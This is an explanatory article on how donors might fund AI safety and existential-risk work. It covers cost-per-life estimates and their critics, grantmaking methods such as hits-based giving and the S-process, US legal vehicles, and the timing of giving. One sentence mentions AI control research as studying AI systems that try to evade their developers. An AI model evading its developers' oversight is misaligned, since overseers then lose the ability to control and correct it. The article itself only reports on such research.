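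Millett and Snyder-Beattie also applied a discount rate of 5% a year, which makes benefits count for less the further away they are. The survey's risk figures then give a cost of $1,300 to $52,000 per year of life, below the $100,000 that rich countries typically consider reasonable for health care. The other two methods give $190,000 to $16 million. Donors who care mainly about the near future would therefore need to believe the higher risk estimates before funding this work to prevent extinction.

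Newberry's update of Matheny's work shows how much such estimates depend on the length and size of the future. He looked at the asteroid searches astronomers have carried out since the 1990s, which cost about $600 million. Before the searches, the chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres wide would hit Earth within a century was about one in 1.5 million. He assumed that such an impact had a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that early detection gave a 5% chance of preventing the harm.

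If humanity stays on Earth and has about 100 trillion lives ahead of it, the searches saved a life for every $18,000 spent. If humanity spreads through the Solar System, each dollar saved about 500 million lives. The two estimates differ only in how many future lives they assume. Even the $18,000 estimate depends on the 5% figure, which Newberry describes as a placeholder.

Estimates for AI safety rest on less evidence than any of these. Astronomers can count asteroids, and the World Bank could study how health systems handle outbreaks. AI safety has no comparable record, so estimates of a grant's effect rely on judgment.

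### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, is among the most detailed critics of these calculations. He told the podcast hosts Pierson and Gibert, in the episode *David Thorstad*, that he does not think existential risk is very high or that the work donors fund is particularly effective. He supports pandemic prevention and credits effective altruists with warning about pandemics before COVID-19, but he disputes that preventing extinction is the best use of money. He thinks preventing malaria may do more good once the estimates of future lives come down.

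One of his main arguments concerns background risk, the danger that remains even if a particular project succeeds. Matheny, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, assumes that averting a catastrophe would let humanity last 1.6 million years, or 16,000 centuries. But suppose the risk of existential catastrophe is 17% this century, as Ord estimates, and stays at 17% in every later century. Averting a catastrophe now would then gain only about six centuries on average (1 ÷ 0.17), so each basis point of risk reduction would be worth about 2,700 times less.

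If a high risk persists, it shortens the future that people are trying to save. This weakens the usual argument that a higher risk is a reason to spend more on reducing it. If the risk is 17% per century, a project that cuts this century's risk by a tenth removes 1.7 percentage points, and each averted catastrophe gains six centuries. If the risk is 1% per century, the same project removes only 0.1 percentage points, but each averted catastrophe gains 100 centuries. The expected gain is a tenth of a century in both cases. Even removing all of this century's risk would be worth one century of human life, whatever the level of risk.

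A century of life for 10 billion people is still an enormous benefit, so the argument barely weakens the case based on people alive today, including the $31 in the worked example. But it does remove the astronomical figures that make preventing extinction seem to outweigh every other cause, however small the chance of success.

#### The time of perils

The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and that, if it survives, the risk will fall by orders of magnitude and stay low. Ord named *The Precipice* after this idea.

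If the risk dropped to 1% per century, averting a catastrophe would gain about 100 centuries. For it to gain the 16,000 centuries in the published estimates, the risk would have to fall to about 0.006% per century and stay there.

Some kinds of progress could have such an effect. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest that settling space might reduce the chance of extinction from disease by many orders of magnitude, since an outbreak on one planet would not necessarily spread to another. Distance would protect less well against a hostile AI system that could travel between planets. Supporters can answer that the transition to advanced AI will happen only once, and that a safe AI system might help to control the remaining dangers. But since 1945, new technologies have added dangers faster than anyone has removed the old ones. Thorstad considers the hypothesis one of the most speculative parts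 of the case for reducing existential risk.

Even a small chance that the hypothesis is true can greatly change a donor's estimate. Someone who gives it a 1% chance, and otherwise expects the 17% risk to persist, should expect averting a catastrophe to gain about 166 centuries, nearly 30 times as many as someone who rules it out. But about 96% of that expected gain comes from a hypothesis the donor thinks is almost certainly false.

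#### Errors in the arithmetic

Thorstad also discusses with Pierson and Gibert how people confuse risk in one period with risk over the whole future. At an extinction risk of 17% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about one in 120 million. Eliminating this century's risk entirely would raise it only to about one in 100 million. So if a claim that some project cuts extinction risk by a tiny fraction of a percentage point refers to risk over all time, even eliminating this century's risk might not be enough to make it true.

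The standard calculations also assume that the population will stay at 10 billion or grow to fill whatever space is available. If people keep having fewer than two children each, it will shrink instead. If it started at 10 billion and halved every century, the whole future would contain about 1.4 trillion years of life, roughly 11,000 times fewer than Matheny assumed. Nobody can forecast birth rates over such long periods, but Matheny's figure also depends on an assumption about them, because it holds the population constant for 1.6 million years.

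Alexandrie and Eden, in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost Effective*, question whether extinction deserves special treatment. Estimates credit preventing extinction with every later generation, but usually credit saving a child from malaria with only one life, even though that child may go on to have children and grandchildren. If changes in population size persist, a disaster that kills half of humanity could also halve every later generation, and ordinary life-saving would have very long-run effects too. The comparison again favours preventing extinction if populations recover to some natural limit after other disasters, because extinction leaves nobody to recover.

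#### Thin evidence

Thorstad admires effective altruism's early work on global health because it rested on good evidence, and he sees the turn to existential risk as a move away from that standard. A charity that distributes bed nets can cite trials in which fewer children died, whereas an AI safety group has to argue that the research it publishes and the people it trains make a catastrophe less likely.

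If a donor compares a hundred projects using very rough estimates, the one that ranks highest will probably be one whose value the donor has overestimated. 80,000 Hours tries to correct for this by assuming that a project is not very effective and revising that assumption only as far as the evidence justifies. An estimate of $31 per life might change little if the evidence is strong, but it should rise a long way towards the cost of ordinary good projects if there is little evidence.

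Millett and Snyder-Beattie reply that uncertainty should usually raise the estimate of risk, because when a model gives a very low probability of extinction, the chance that the model is wrong can matter more than the probability it gives. This is a good answer to someone who dismisses the danger, but it is less useful for choosing a grant, because a project whose effects are uncertain might do nothing or make matters worse. Thorstad believes some lobbying on AI risk has done harm by provoking a backlash against regulation of more immediate problems, such as deepfake pornography and fraud.

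### Tiny probabilities of vast value

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save far more lives in expectation than the most effective near-term charities. That reduction would save an expected 80 lives if we count only the 8 billion people alive today. It would save a million using Newberry's estimate of the number of future lives on Earth, and ten billion billion if humanity fills the Solar System.

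With so many future lives at stake, almost any scheme can be made to look worthwhile. A proposal with a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of saving the Solar System's future would be worth a billion lives in expectation, so a donor who maximized expected lives saved would fund it instead of saving a million people for certain. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Many people think a theory that recommends it must contain a mistake, but the mistake is hard to identify.

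One proposal is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in 100,000, but this can exclude grants that would together have a much larger effect. In the worked example, a grant of $1 million reduces the risk of extinction by about one in 250,000. A donor with that threshold would turn down each of 1,800 such grants, even though together they would cut the risk by one in 200. Small probabilities like these are ordinary. For example, a single vote has little chance of deciding an election, but it is still reasonable for a party to seek a million votes.

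The worry is more serious when the small probability is the chance that a theory about the future is true. Grants that each lower the risk a little can add up. But if the time of perils hypothesis is false, it is false for all 1,800 grants, and no amount of giving will produce the 16,000 centuries in the calculation.

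## How do large donors decide what to fund?

Large donors can rarely calculate what a grant will achieve, so they rely on general policies about how much failure to accept, how to split money between causes and whose judgment to trust. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, changed several of its policies in 2026 to make bigger grants faster.

### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means accepting many failed grants in the hope that a few large successes will more than make up for them. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 deaths with one that has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both prevent 500 deaths on average, so a donor who maximizes expected value should value them equally.

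Suppose a donor makes ten of the risky grants, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Successes among ten grants | Probability | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 5,000 |
| 2 | 19% | 10,000 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 15,000 or more |

Ten safe grants would prevent 5,000 deaths for certain. Ten risky grants would also prevent 5,000 on average, but there is a 35% chance that they would prevent none. If the donor made 50 risky grants, the chance that all of them would fail would drop to about 0.5%. Making more grants reduces the risk this much only if they fail for different reasons. Fifty AI safety projects that all relied on the same mistaken forecast of how AI will develop would fail together.

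The example also assumes that the donor knows the chance of success. If that chance were really 5%, the risky grants would prevent half as many deaths as the safe ones. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants.

In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said it was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and that it would not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement. It reasoned that other funders usually support well-proven and popular ideas. One of its examples was Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when the subject was highly controversial. Coefficient Giving still asks for clear goals, and it turns down projects if its staff can't tell what success would look like.

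Open Philanthropy accepted that outsiders would often think it overconfident and underinformed, and that these critics would sometimes be right. Its approach is hard to judge from outside because a reckless grant and a far-sighted one can look the same for years.

### Worldview diversification

Large donors must also choose between causes that are hard to compare. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. They cover global health, global catastrophic risk, scientific progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. The organisation divides its money among them, which is why the main funder of AI safety also pays for malaria prevention and campaigns against caging hens.

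In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky estimates that campaigns against cages for hens do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best health charities if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's. If hens' suffering doesn't matter at all, the campaigns achieve nothing. More research on the campaigns would not settle how much hens' suffering matters.

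One argument for splitting the money is that each cause runs out of excellent projects. Karnofsky guessed that in a field such as AI safety, giving ten times as much might do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. An even split then does 14 units of good, while putting everything into the best one does only 10.

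On the same assumptions, concentrating the money does more good if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, and the hen example shows that the gap could easily be larger. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one worldview is orders of magnitude better. His guess about diminishing returns applied to giving beyond tens of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving now commits far more than that to AI safety, so its staff evidently see many more good projects than he did then.

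In his other main argument, he imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever becomes rich should support the others' causes too. If ten times the money does only twice the good, a rich person who keeps a tenth of the budget for their favourite cause still achieves half as much there as the whole budget would, while everyone else gains a lot.

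Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that separate budgets can imply inconsistent values. Suppose $100 buys one year of human life in either year, or better conditions for 1,000 hens this year but only 500 next year. A donor who spends $100 on each cause in both years gains two years of human life and helps 1,500 hens. Spending $200 on hens this year and $200 on health next year would gain the same two years of life and help 2,000 hens.

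Coefficient Giving argues in its defence that moral outlooks may share no common scale, so it accepts that it won't do the most good by any single standard. That does not answer the example, in which a different split is at least as good by both standards. A better defence is that donors seldom know next year's costs, and charities can't hire people if their budgets disappear every other year.

### Who chooses the grants

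Coefficient Giving began as an alternative to staffing a private foundation. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy, that she and Dustin Moskovitz worked with the charity evaluator GiveWell to create a separate research project that other donors could also use.

Most of its grants start with a staff investigation. Specialists get to know a field, look for people worth funding and examine their plans. The lead investigator writes an internal case for the grant, forecasts its chance of success and explains the main doubts before someone else decides whether to fund it. This works well when the staff know the field and its people, but they may overlook good candidates outside their circle.

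An open call for proposals can reach some of those people. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving published a detailed list of technical AI safety topics and invited researchers to apply. The call helped its technical team make more than 200 grants that year, averaging somewhat under $800,000. However, someone has to read all the applications, and researchers have a reason to reshape their ideas to fit the list.

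In regranting, a funder gives chosen individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. It suits small, urgent projects because no committee has to meet. Manifund, whose platform includes regrantors, recorded 234 grants totalling about $6 million in 2025, an average of roughly $26,000. Coefficient Giving's chief executive says delegating grants to other organisations can be very effective, but doubts that moving grantmakers onto someone else's payroll saves much work.

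A pooled fund combines many donors' money and lets its managers choose the grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, for example, typically gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals and new projects. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, the announcement of an earlier fast-funding scheme, objects that donors to such funds give up control and get little insight into where their money goes.

### The S-process

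The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to let donors delegate while keeping control. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits the method to Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. The S stands for "simulation", and a grant round works like this:

1. Several recommenders read the applications. For each applicant, they draw a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do as the grant gets larger.
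2. The recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their curves.
3. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, which show how much to trust each one with the next dollar.
4. An algorithm assigns money wherever the next dollar has the highest value, until the budget runs out.
5. The funder looks at the result and makes the final decision.

Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to allocate. She values the first $100,000 for project A at 10 points per dollar and the next $100,000 at 4. For project B, she values the first $100,000 at 7 points per dollar and the next $100,000 at 5. The algorithm funds the portions valued at 10, 7 and 5 points per dollar, so A gets $100,000 and B gets $200,000.

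The software does not let a curve rise, so recommenders cannot say that later dollars are worth more than earlier ones. This is a problem for a project that needs $500,000 to hire a team and could do nothing useful with $50,000.

Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports a round in which twelve recommenders helped distribute $19.86 million of Tallinn's money. Six worked on the main track, three on a freedom track and three on a fairness track. An artificial thirteenth recommender, which averaged everyone's curves, allocated $1.69 million of the total.

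The method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. The AI Futures Project, for example, was recommended for $505,000, of which $352,000 came from the freedom track and nothing from the fairness track. The Charter Cities Institute was recommended for $119,000 even though two recommenders publicly disowned the grant. This fits hits-based giving, but one recommender's enthusiasm may be a mistake the others have spotted.

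*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) offers the same method to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year, with a new round every three months. When funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, one funder might be giving away $3 million and want a project to have $100,000, while another is giving away $1 million and wants it to have $150,000. The larger funder pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller funder pays $25,000. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

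Lightcone Commons adds a 3% fee for itself and 2% for the evaluators whose advice the funder follows. Habryka estimates that a funder needs about 10 hours to decide which evaluators to trust, or 50 hours to choose projects directly. The 2% fee pays evaluators for work that others often do unpaid, but it also gives them a reason to recommend spending the money rather than holding it back.

### Coefficient Giving's changes in 2026

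Coefficient Giving's staff still lead grant investigations, but these are now much shorter. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Staff have also cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. The organisation is hurrying partly to get charities ready for new donors, and partly because powerful AI may arrive within a few years.

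Coefficient Giving approved its fastest large grant 12 days after the first conversation. The $10 million will help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving describes this as an initial grant, so it can look at the early results before it commits more.

The $160 million for Resolution is a much bigger commitment to an organisation with no track record of its own. It equals nearly half of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. Staff are relying mainly on the people involved, above all Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving.

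Redwood Research and Epoch AI already have track records to examine. Redwood, which will get over $70 million, helped develop AI control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to evade its developers. Epoch's three-year grant of $68 million is more than double what it received from Coefficient Giving in the previous four years, so its average annual support will be at least 2.6 times as large. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity and to study AI's economic effects as well as its technical progress.

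Where no suitable organisation exists, Coefficient Giving tries to create one. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to propose ambitious AI safety organisations. It also uses talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals and holds pitch days with other groups. The staff particularly hope to attract people from leading AI companies.

Helping a founder initially takes far more staff time per dollar than renewing an existing grant. Coefficient Giving's chief executive argues that the effort can be worthwhile because a successful new organisation can later use much more money. He expects some teams to concentrate on new groups and others on existing ones, since both need the same grantmakers' time.

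### Speed and scrutiny

Requiring more reviewers to approve a grant stops more bad grants, but also more good ones. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals, 80 good and 20 bad, and each reviewer independently rejects half the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones. With one reviewer, 72 good proposals and 10 bad ones pass. If three reviewers must all approve, about 58 good proposals and two or three bad ones pass.

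The two additional reviewers therefore stop about seven bad grants, but they also stop about 14 good ones. That is worthwhile only if the average bad grant does nearly twice as much harm as the average good grant does good. Quick approval makes more sense for a research grant that would at worst waste money than for a campaign that could discredit a policy, or for biological research that could help someone make a weapon. Coefficient Giving's chief executive similarly recommends shorter investigations for lower-risk grants.

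The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round is a rare case where fast and slow funding decisions can be compared. Before the full process ended, selected people had made about $4.8 million of "speculation grants" on their own judgment. About $850,000 of that, or 18%, exceeded what the recommenders later thought the recipients should get. More than half of the excess came from one $480,000 grant to a laboratory at the Australian National University, for which the full process recommended $32,000.

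These figures suggest that most of the fast money went to groups that careful reviewers also wanted to fund, and that one large mistake, if it was a mistake, can outweigh many small ones. They do not show which judgment was better. Lightcone Commons gives its fast grantmakers a reason to be careful, because if a project later wins money in a full round, the first part of that money refills the budget of the grantmaker who funded it early.

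### How well have past grants done?

Most of the published evidence comes from funders describing their own grants. Coefficient Giving lists among its successes early support for David Baker's protein-design laboratory, seven years before he shared a Nobel Prize, and for campaigns that won cage-free promises from over 2,700 companies. Its listed disappointments include research on genetically altering mosquitoes, which has not yet saved lives, and lobbying after COVID-19 that failed to secure most of the proposed government funding for pandemic preparedness.

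None of the three successes it describes in detail is mainly about catastrophic risk, though the pandemic grants are. Its best-documented early success in AI safety is the training programme MATS. It first supported MATS with $250,000 in 2019, when some people connected to a Stanford student initiative were running the programme as a side project. The programme's growth since then is good evidence that the grant helped build a workforce of researchers, but it does not show how much safer they have made AI.

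The historical successes have a similar weakness, because people remember the contraceptive pill and forget the projects that failed. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this possible bias in 2016 but said its examples did not come from a huge number of attempts. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to measure the success rate, with a payment of $1,500 for anyone who would carry it out.

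Such a study would have to define success before looking at the results and compare funded projects with similar ones that the funder rejected, since some of the funded projects would have found money elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's investigators already forecast how their grants will turn out and track the outcomes. Publishing all those forecasts, including the failures, would be more informative than a list of favourite grants.

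### What American law permits

A donor's choice of legal vehicle limits how the money can be used. The table summarises the main US options. "Lobbying" here means trying to influence particular legislation, so most independent research and general education about AI do not count.

| Who receives the money | Tax deduction for the donor | Lobbying | Election campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public charity, under section 501(c)(3) | Yes | Limited | None |
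| Private foundation | Yes, with lower ceilings | Almost none | None |
| Donor-advised fund | Yes | Only through charities it supports | None |
| Advocacy group, under section 501(c)(4) | No | Unlimited | Yes, but not as its main activity |
| The donor's own limited company (LLC) | Only when it gives to charity | Unlimited | Yes, within campaign law |
| Candidate for federal office | No | – | $3,500 per election in 2025–26 |
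| Super PAC | No | – | Unlimited, but independent of candidates |

Many charities choose to have their lobbying spending limited on a sliding scale. A charity that spends $2 million a year on its mission may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying. The limit never exceeds $1 million, so a charity that spends $50 million a year can spend at most 2% of it on lobbying. A private foundation can support a charity that lobbies, as long as it does not earmark the grant for lobbying.

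Organisations that want to do both research and politics often set up two bodies. For example, the Center for AI Safety is a charity, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a separate advocacy group. In its 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.1 million for the charity and $1.6 million for the advocacy group. Lightcone Commons can arrange grants to charities, advocacy groups, individuals and companies.

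Donors need to decide whether to make political gifts before they claim the tax deduction, because money in a donor-advised fund cannot later go to a candidate. Anthropic's employees, for example, can fund safety research from such accounts but must use other money for political gifts.

### What a small donor can add

Suppose a charity needs $1 million and Coefficient Giving will cover whatever other donors don't. If a small donor gives $10,000, the charity still gets $1 million and Coefficient Giving saves $10,000, so the gift in effect pays for the next project on Coefficient Giving's list. That may still do a lot of good, but a gift usually adds more when it goes to something the large funder would not have paid for.

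Coefficient Giving turns down most of the opportunities it sees, sometimes because it lacks staff time or because another funder would be more suitable. Good Ventures, its largest source of money, has said it is not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work. Coefficient Giving's staff say that good proposals in that area are scarcer than money, so a donor should check whether a particular group needs funding. Some groups also want money from several sources so they can criticise AI companies without worrying about one donor's connections.

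Small donors may know people whom professional grantmakers have never met. Paying a talented acquaintance's rent for three months while she tests a research idea could cost $10,000. A large funder might need an unreasonable amount of staff time to evaluate such a small request. The donor should still ask someone independent to review the plan, since it is easy to overrate a friend's idea.

Election law also makes small donors relatively more important. An individual, however rich, can give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. A hundred people who each give $1,000 can therefore provide $100,000, far more than one rich donor can give the candidate directly, although the rich donor can spend without limit through a super PAC.

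Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors can sensibly concentrate on one cause, since their gifts are too small to use up that cause's best opportunities. It also publishes yearly suggestions for individual donors. Habryka recommends taking 50 hours to choose projects directly, which for someone giving $5,000 is an hour for every $100. Unless they already know of a promising project, they will probably do better to follow Coefficient Giving's suggestions or give to a pooled fund.

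## Should donors spend now or save for later?

A donor should give now if a dollar given today would do more good than the same dollar invested and given later. For AI safety, the case for giving soon is fairly strong, because much more money may reach the field within a few years and advanced AI may arrive before long-term savings are of any use. The case is weaker for causes that are unlikely to receive such an influx, and even AI safety donors have reasons to save some of their money.

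### The rule

To decide, a donor can estimate what a dollar would be worth if they held it back:

value of waiting = growth of the investment × chance that the money survives and still matters × (good per dollar later ÷ good per dollar now)

Waiting is better than giving now if the growth of the investment, times the chance that the money stays useful, times the good a dollar does later relative to today, is above 1. Suppose a donor can earn 5% a year for ten years, and each year there is a 2% chance that something makes the money useless. The investment grows by a factor of 1.63 and the chance that it stays useful is 82%, which multiply to 1.33. Waiting is then better if a dollar in ten years does more than about 75% as much good as it does today.

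The last term is the hardest to estimate. It rises if donors learn which projects work, and falls if other donors fund the best projects first. The middle term covers market crashes and catastrophes, but it should also cover the risk that the donor will no longer want to give. If there is only a 70% chance that the donor still will in ten years, the 1.33 drops to 0.93, and giving now is better even if nothing else changes.

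### Patient and impatient donors

The simplest argument for waiting is compound interest. 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to* gives the example of $1,000 invested at 5% a year, which grows to more than $125,000 after 100 years and about $17 million after 200.

In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, the Oxford economist Trammell (2024) asks what a patient donor should do when other donors to the same cause are less patient. In his model, two funders each have a fixed sum, earn the same interest and face diminishing returns to their combined spending at any one time. They differ only in their discount rates. A funder with a 5% rate values a benefit 5% less for each year it is delayed.

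If returns are logarithmic, a funder acting alone would spend a share of its money each year equal to its discount rate, such as 5% for an impatient funder and 1% for a patient one. But when the two support the same cause, the patient funder spends nothing until the impatient one has spent all its money. Until then, the impatient funder is already spending more on the present than the patient one would like.

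The next table applies Trammell's formula to funders with discount rates of 5% and 1%.

| Patient funder's share of the money | Years before it starts spending |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24 |
| 10% | 61 |
| 1% | 108 |

The impatient funder also gains from moving first. If the two had equal sums and had to set their plans at the same time, the patient one would take over after 36 years. Instead, this happens after 24 years, because the impatient funder knows the patient one will take over and so spends faster.

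A rule that forces spending can therefore be very costly to a patient donor. American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year. In the model, a patient funder with a tiny share of the money would give up almost all of that share to escape such a rule. Trammell uses this to defend donor-advised funds, which critics accuse of hoarding and which a 2021 US Senate bill would have required to pay out faster. A donor who leaves money in an account may be waiting for a time when others spend less, though they may also just be putting off a decision.

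#### Does this apply to extinction?

Trammell argues that patient donors, who care most about the distant future, need not be the first to pay for preventing extinction. They could instead invest their money and spend more on preventing it later, and preventing it at either time preserves humanity's future. A patient donor should wait if a dollar invested now would reduce the later risk by more than a dollar spent now would reduce the present risk. Otherwise, patient and impatient donors should both give now.

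The risk that a catastrophe happens before saved money is spent is also a weaker reason to spend now than it may seem. Money saved for 2028 is wasted if a nuclear war ends civilisation in 2027, but so is money spent preventing a war in 2027 if another war ends civilisation in 2028. When the risk recurs every year, these two possibilities roughly cancel.

Spending now has an advantage over saving if the danger is a single event with an unknown date, which is how many people think of the arrival of advanced AI. Research finished in 2026 could help whether advanced AI arrives in 2027 or 2035, while money saved until 2030 can help only if it arrives in 2035.

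#### What the model leaves out

Trammell assumes that there are only two funders and one cause, that investments carry no risk, and that each funder knows exactly what the other wants and is spending. If the impatient funder doubts that the patient one will ever pay, it may spend slowly, as though it were the only funder. The model also has many other outcomes, including agreements that leave both funders better off than if one waits for the other to finish spending.

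Donors differ in patience. In a survey Trammell cites, 44% of 377 respondents from the effective altruism community did not discount future benefits merely for being in the future, while 10% discounted them by at least 5% a year. But in his model, impatient donors have their money from the start and spend it down, whereas much of the money that might go to AI safety has yet to arrive. A patient donor who wants to spend when others spend least might therefore give before that money arrives, or wait until it has been spent if they expect there to be anything useful left to fund.

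### Early risks and early work

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that, other things being equal, people should work earlier and prioritize risks that might come early. If AI arrives in ten years, only people working now can help make it safe, and each person's work is worth more because fewer people will have contributed than if it arrives in 50.

He compares work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years from now ("later"). His formula has three parts:

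value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (chance of soon ÷ chance of later) × (relevance of today's work to soon ÷ its relevance to later) × (total work later ÷ total work soon)

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute gave median guesses of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, extra work to prepare for AI that comes soon was about three times as valuable as extra work to prepare for AI that comes later, even though the researchers thought AI was much more likely to come later.

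That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much people do in future. Cotton-Barratt also tries the opposite assumption, that adding 1% to the work done so far leaves the total 1% higher permanently. The researchers' median guess was that three times as much work had been done on the later problem as on the soon problem, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. Under this assumption, work on the later problem is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the soon problem.

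He thinks the truth lies between the two results. The guesses also varied widely. The three-part formula gives 0.12 with the lowest guesses and 153 with the highest, so the 3.3 is weak evidence on its own. The reason behind it, that nobody can go back and do more work on a danger that came early, still holds.

The median guess of 0.22 for the relative chance of early AI is also more than ten years old. A donor who thinks AI is equally likely to come soon or later would replace 0.22 with 1, and both calculations would then favour soon-work, by factors of 15 and 3. But the figures for how much work each problem receives are just as old, and much of the recent money has gone to people who expect AI soon.

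Cotton-Barratt suspects that fear of embarrassment also leads people to neglect early dangers. If someone spends 20 years preparing for early AI and it doesn't come, the work will look foolish, even if preparing was a sensible bet.

### A spending schedule for AI safety

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tries to calculate how fast donors should spend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities in every area. The paper models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and starts with $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

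In the model, the amount of new research each year is proportional to that year's research spending raised to the power of 0.3, so doubling the budget produces only 23% more. Spending on influence has even steeper diminishing returns, and influence loses half its value in about three years. As research and influence build up, the chance that AGI goes well rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. A computer searches for the spending schedule that gives the best overall chance, given the user's beliefs about when AGI will come.

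The table shows the average share of its money the funder should spend each year until 2030. The bottom row has ranges because Cook and Corlouer report slightly different figures for the same cases.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | AGI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that donors were spending at most 3% a year. Compared with a steady 4%, the best schedule improved the model's measure of success by 12% to 39% if AGI was due around 2030, and by 2% to 12% if it was due around 2050. So spending too slowly was a serious mistake if AGI was near but a fairly small one if it was far off.

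Both the fastest and the slowest spending occur when the problem is hard, because of the S-shaped curve. If AGI is decades away, the funder can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. If AGI is close, it has no time to save, so it spends quickly. A richer funder can reach the steep part sooner, and the best schedule was much faster when the funder started with ten times as much money.

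The model's numbers deserve limited trust. Cook chose its roughly 40 inputs and says he spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. The model leaves out research funded by others, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes that the funder's money grows smoothly, when in practice a few rich donors may arrive at once. Cook and Corlouer added new funders in some early tests and doubted that this would change their advice much.

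The collapse of FTX is a good argument for counting the risk of losing money that is saved for later. A month earlier, Cook had estimated the wealth available to effective altruism at about $32 billion, more than half of which was the $17 billion fortune of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

### If the field's spending triples

Suppose AI safety funding rises from the $1.8 billion expected in 2026 to $6 billion in 2028, and that investments return 15% a year. A dollar invested now would grow to $1.32 by 2028. Under logarithmic returns, each dollar spent in 2028 would do 30% as much good as a dollar spent now (1.8 ÷ 6). A dollar held back until then would therefore do about 40% as much good as a dollar given today (1.32 × 0.30).

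The break-even point is $1.8 billion × 1.32, or about $2.4 billion. Donors should give now if the field will spend more than that in 2028, and wait if it will spend less. The next table also shows the result if returns diminish more slowly, in line with the square root of spending.

| Field's spending in 2028 | Value of a dollar held back, logarithmic returns | Value of a dollar held back, square-root returns |
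|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | 132% | 132% |
| $3 billion | 79% | 102% |
| $6 billion | 40% | 72% |
| $10 billion | 24% | 56% |

The $6 billion is only an illustration, and reaching it would require the new donors to give quickly. Suppose a tenth of the $144 billion in charitable shares from Anthropic and its staff is for AI safety, and existing funders keep giving $1.8 billion a year. To bring the total to $6 billion, the new donors would have to give about 29% of their $14.4 billion in a year. If they gave 10%, the rate Ransohoff assumes, the total would be $3.2 billion, and a dollar held back would be worth 73% as much as a dollar given now. At 1.5%, the upper end of the historical rate, the total would be $2 billion, and a dollar held back would be worth 118% as much.

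The calculation also assumes that diminishing returns start afresh each year. This is reasonable if the limit is how many good researchers and managers are seeking funding in a given year. But if all that matters is how much research is finished before advanced AI arrives, a dollar spent in any year adds to the same total. In that case, a donor who waits two years can buy 32% more, as long as advanced AI doesn't arrive first.

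These figures are enough for a small donor, whose gift hardly affects total spending. Large funders do affect it, and when they move money forward, the next dollar becomes less valuable now and more valuable later. With $1.8 billion in 2026 and $6 billion planned for 2028, donors as a group should bring forward about $1.4 billion. Spending would then be $3.2 billion in 2026 and $4.2 billion in 2028, and there would be no benefit to moving more. In practice, many Anthropic shareholders can't yet sell, so the early giving has to come from other donors.

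### The case for giving before Anthropic's staff

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025), Kaufman explained why he was considering drawing on his savings to give more than his usual 50%. He imagined a charity that would get $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or give half each year. The $100,000 that could go to either year would increase this year's funding by 9% or next year's by 1%. Under logarithmic returns, it would do nearly nine times as much good this year as next.

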